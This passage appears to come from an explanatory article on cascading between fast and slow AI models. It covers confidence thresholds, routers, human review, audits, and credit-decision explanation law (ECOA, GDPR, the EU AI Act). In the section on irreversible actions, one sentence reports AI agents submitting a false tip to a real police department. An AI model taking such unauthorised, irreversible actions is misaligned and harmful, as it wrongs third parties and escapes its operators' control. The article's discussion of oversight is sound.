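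The claim-checking row doesn't show that Jev's confidence helps decide which claims to escalate. When Do Rosario and Atef escalated claims at random, at about the same cost, accuracy was just as good. Jev and Astra were almost equally accurate on their own, at 73.3% and 73.8%, so using Jev's confidence could add little, and a sample of 495 claims is too small to reveal a small benefit. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

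The cascade was about as accurate overall as Astra alone, but it approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra and 23.2% for Jev. A company that mainly fears passing on falsehoods would therefore be better protected by Astra alone.

How researchers choose the threshold also affects these results. The cascade from do Rosario and Atef appeared to reach 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same claims they used to score the cascade, but the figure fell to 74.1% when they scored it on different claims. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold for the first row of the table before looking at the test results, so their gain doesn't have this problem.

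### Choosing when to think

A *router* chooses a model or a way of thinking from the question alone. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) surveys routers and cascades. A router avoids fast attempts that would have failed, but *When to Think Deeply* (2026) points out that it also loses useful evidence, because the content, format and uncertainty of a fast answer can reveal whether it is likely to be right. In that paper's system, the model always answers fast first, and a controller then decides whether to release the answer or make the model deliberate. When a fast answer costs as little as one of Jev's, skipping it saves hardly anything.

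In *DynamicMind*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a small router to choose between prompts for fast, normal and slow thinking. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a small, now outdated model, on questions about mathematics, common sense, science and other subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 50.3% | 8 |
| Always normal | 62.0% | 116 |
| Always slow | 67.6% | 408 |
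| Router chooses | 62.4% | 95 |

The router was about as accurate as the normal prompt and used fewer tokens, but it was five points less accurate than always reasoning slowly. With a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 77.5%, against 76.3% for the normal prompt, and used slightly more tokens. The normal prompt therefore already provided most of the benefit of choosing a mode.

Some current reasoning models set how much they reason about each question. In the claim-checking test, Astra used no reasoning tokens on 407 of the 495 claims at its low effort setting and on 77 at its high one. Accuracy was 73.8% at low effort and 74.1% at high, a difference well within chance, so the extra reasoning improved accuracy little. However, Astra was prompted not to write out its reasoning, and it might have been more accurate with a prompt that encouraged reasoning.

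A model that chooses when to reason step by step can't account for how serious a mistake would be unless someone supplies that information. IBM researchers have proposed a design called SOFAI, for Slow and Fast AI, in which a separate module chooses between fast and slow reasoning. According to Brodsky's article on IBM's website, *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, a fast solver always goes first, and the module accepts its answer if the answer is plausible and the stakes are low. Otherwise, the module can return the answer with feedback for another fast attempt or call a slower solver. Francesca Rossi, who leads the work, says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

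### A hiring shortlist

Some systems escalate a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases. The hiring marketplace Jack & Jill has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for closer review. Jack & Jill first compared Jev with its existing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) summarizes these results, which come from TypeSafe AI, the company that sells Jev.

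The switch cut the cost of scoring 1,000 candidates by 88%, from about 76 cents to 9 cents. That saves only about $4 per job, so even a slight drop in the quality of the shortlists could cost more than the switch saved. The test showed no sign of a drop, but if managers met only candidates who had passed an earlier screen, the results left out any good candidates whom that screen had rejected.

The most serious error here is ranking a strong candidate in the bottom 4,000, because those candidates are rejected without a second review. That review can still catch a weak candidate in the top 2,000. Jack & Jill could estimate how many strong candidates it loses by sending a random sample of all rejected candidates to the second review.

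### When confidence misses the mistake

In the first test in the cascade table, the escalated pairs contained 85% of Jev's errors. The other 15%, about 22 errors, were among the roughly 1,100 answers accepted without a check. Li and colleagues found that such confident errors were more common when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately. At a confidence of 0.9 or above, Jev was wrong on 7.9% of those pairs but on only 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was the more elaborate one.

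On one kind of task, no confidence threshold would have helped decide which answers to escalate. When Jev had to say whether a general chatbot reply contained false information, without any reference text, it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.91, and it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The two GPT models tested alongside it were also near chance and just as confident, so escalating to either of them would not have improved the answers.

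A threshold can also stop working when the cases change. Li and colleagues' method set a threshold of 0.7 for a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 96 sample pairs. Only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about correctness. On new JudgeBench pairs, the cascade escalated too few cases and scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

Their remedy is to accept a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy, allowing for the small sample, stays within two points. With about 100 labeled cases, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Rafe and Das tried a stricter method, which guarantees with 90% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. With this method, the share of the 150-option requests that Jev could answer fell from 93% to 53%, and the share of the workflow decisions fell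 from 17% to 8%. The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three inexpensive language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the models had erred independently. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and using more expensive models as the second stage didn't help.

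Li and colleagues got a very different result on JudgeBench, where Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. JudgeBench covers subjects such as mathematics and code, where a model can work out the right answer by reasoning. The grading tasks required models to match human raters, and on most of the rating scales the models agreed with one another more than with the raters. If the raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, more reasoning wouldn't reveal them. A person who knows the conventions, or a set of graded examples, would be a better second stage.

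People can repeat a model's mistakes too, if they lose vigilance as Kahneman and Klein feared. Suppose the reviewers in the bank example would get 90% of the doubtful queries right on their own, but accept Jev's answer without thinking 60% of the time. Their accuracy falls to 0.6 × 63.1 + 0.4 × 90, or about 74%. If an error costs $5, each $0.50 check prevents about $0.54 in errors, compared with $1.35 for an independent check.

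The company can reduce this problem by hiding Jev's answer until reviewers have recorded their own judgments. Li and colleagues similarly hid Jev's verdict from Astra. The company can also mix in cases where it knows the model is wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Auditing the accepted answers

When the company escalates only low-confidence answers, nobody checks the ones it accepts, so it also needs to check a random sample of those. In the confident half of the bank queries, 3.7% of Jev's answers were wrong. An audit of 300 of these answers would find about 11 errors, though the number would usually vary between 5 and 18 by chance. If a new product tripled the error rate, the audit would find about 33, a clear warning. At $0.50 a check, the audit would cost $150. An audit of only 50 answers would find no errors about one time in seven, even at the original error rate.

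AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service that sends people either low-confidence predictions or random samples. Amazon closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, but the method doesn't depend on any particular product.

The auditor shouldn't be another language model unless somebody has checked that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A person who judges without seeing the model's answer is better, and checking the outcome, such as whether the customer had to contact the bank again, is often better than either. An audit also gives the company new labeled cases for updating its threshold.

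### Cases to escalate however confident the model is

Confidence often fails to identify requests that a system wasn't designed for. Rafe and Das set a threshold that kept Jev's errors on the 150 known kinds of request near 5%. Jev still assigned one of those kinds to 31% of the requests that fit none of them. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%, with almost no effect on the known requests. Kev-9B let through only 1.5% of the unknown requests but could answer just 61% of the known ones, compared with 92% for Jev.

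A company can also decide what to escalate using signs that don't come from the model. It could escalate every ticket that is in a language it hasn't tested, mentions a product launched since the last test, or is much longer than any ticket in its sample.

**Irreversible actions.** O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report in *Suspicious Minds* that Anthropic's AI agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, an action that can't be undone. The cost rule still holds for such actions, but it needs a more precise probability than anyone is likely to have. Jev's probabilities are rounded, so when it gives 1.00, the chance of error could still be nearly one in 200. If an error costs $50,000, the expected loss could be almost $250, which would pay for a careful human check. Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead, for example by holding a large payment for a day before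 sending it.

The law may entitle the person affected by a decision to an explanation, even when the decision comes from a system that has a good track record but that nobody understands. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The regulation doesn't accept failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason. The official commentary adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to requiring faithfulness. A model's estimated probability of default doesn't identify those factors.

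In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, for example with the affected person's explicit consent, but that person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Adding someone who merely approves the software's output doesn't avoid the rule. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

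Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and to amend Article 22 of the GDPR, so companies need to check which versions and dates now apply.

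Asking a language model to explain a decision model's answer afterward wouldn't reliably meet these duties, because the explanation could be plausible but not give the actual reasons for the decision. A lender could instead let the fast model approve clear cases and send every likely refusal to an employee with the authority to overturn it. Since people also misreport their reasons, the employee should apply written lending criteria and record which ones the applicant failed to meet.
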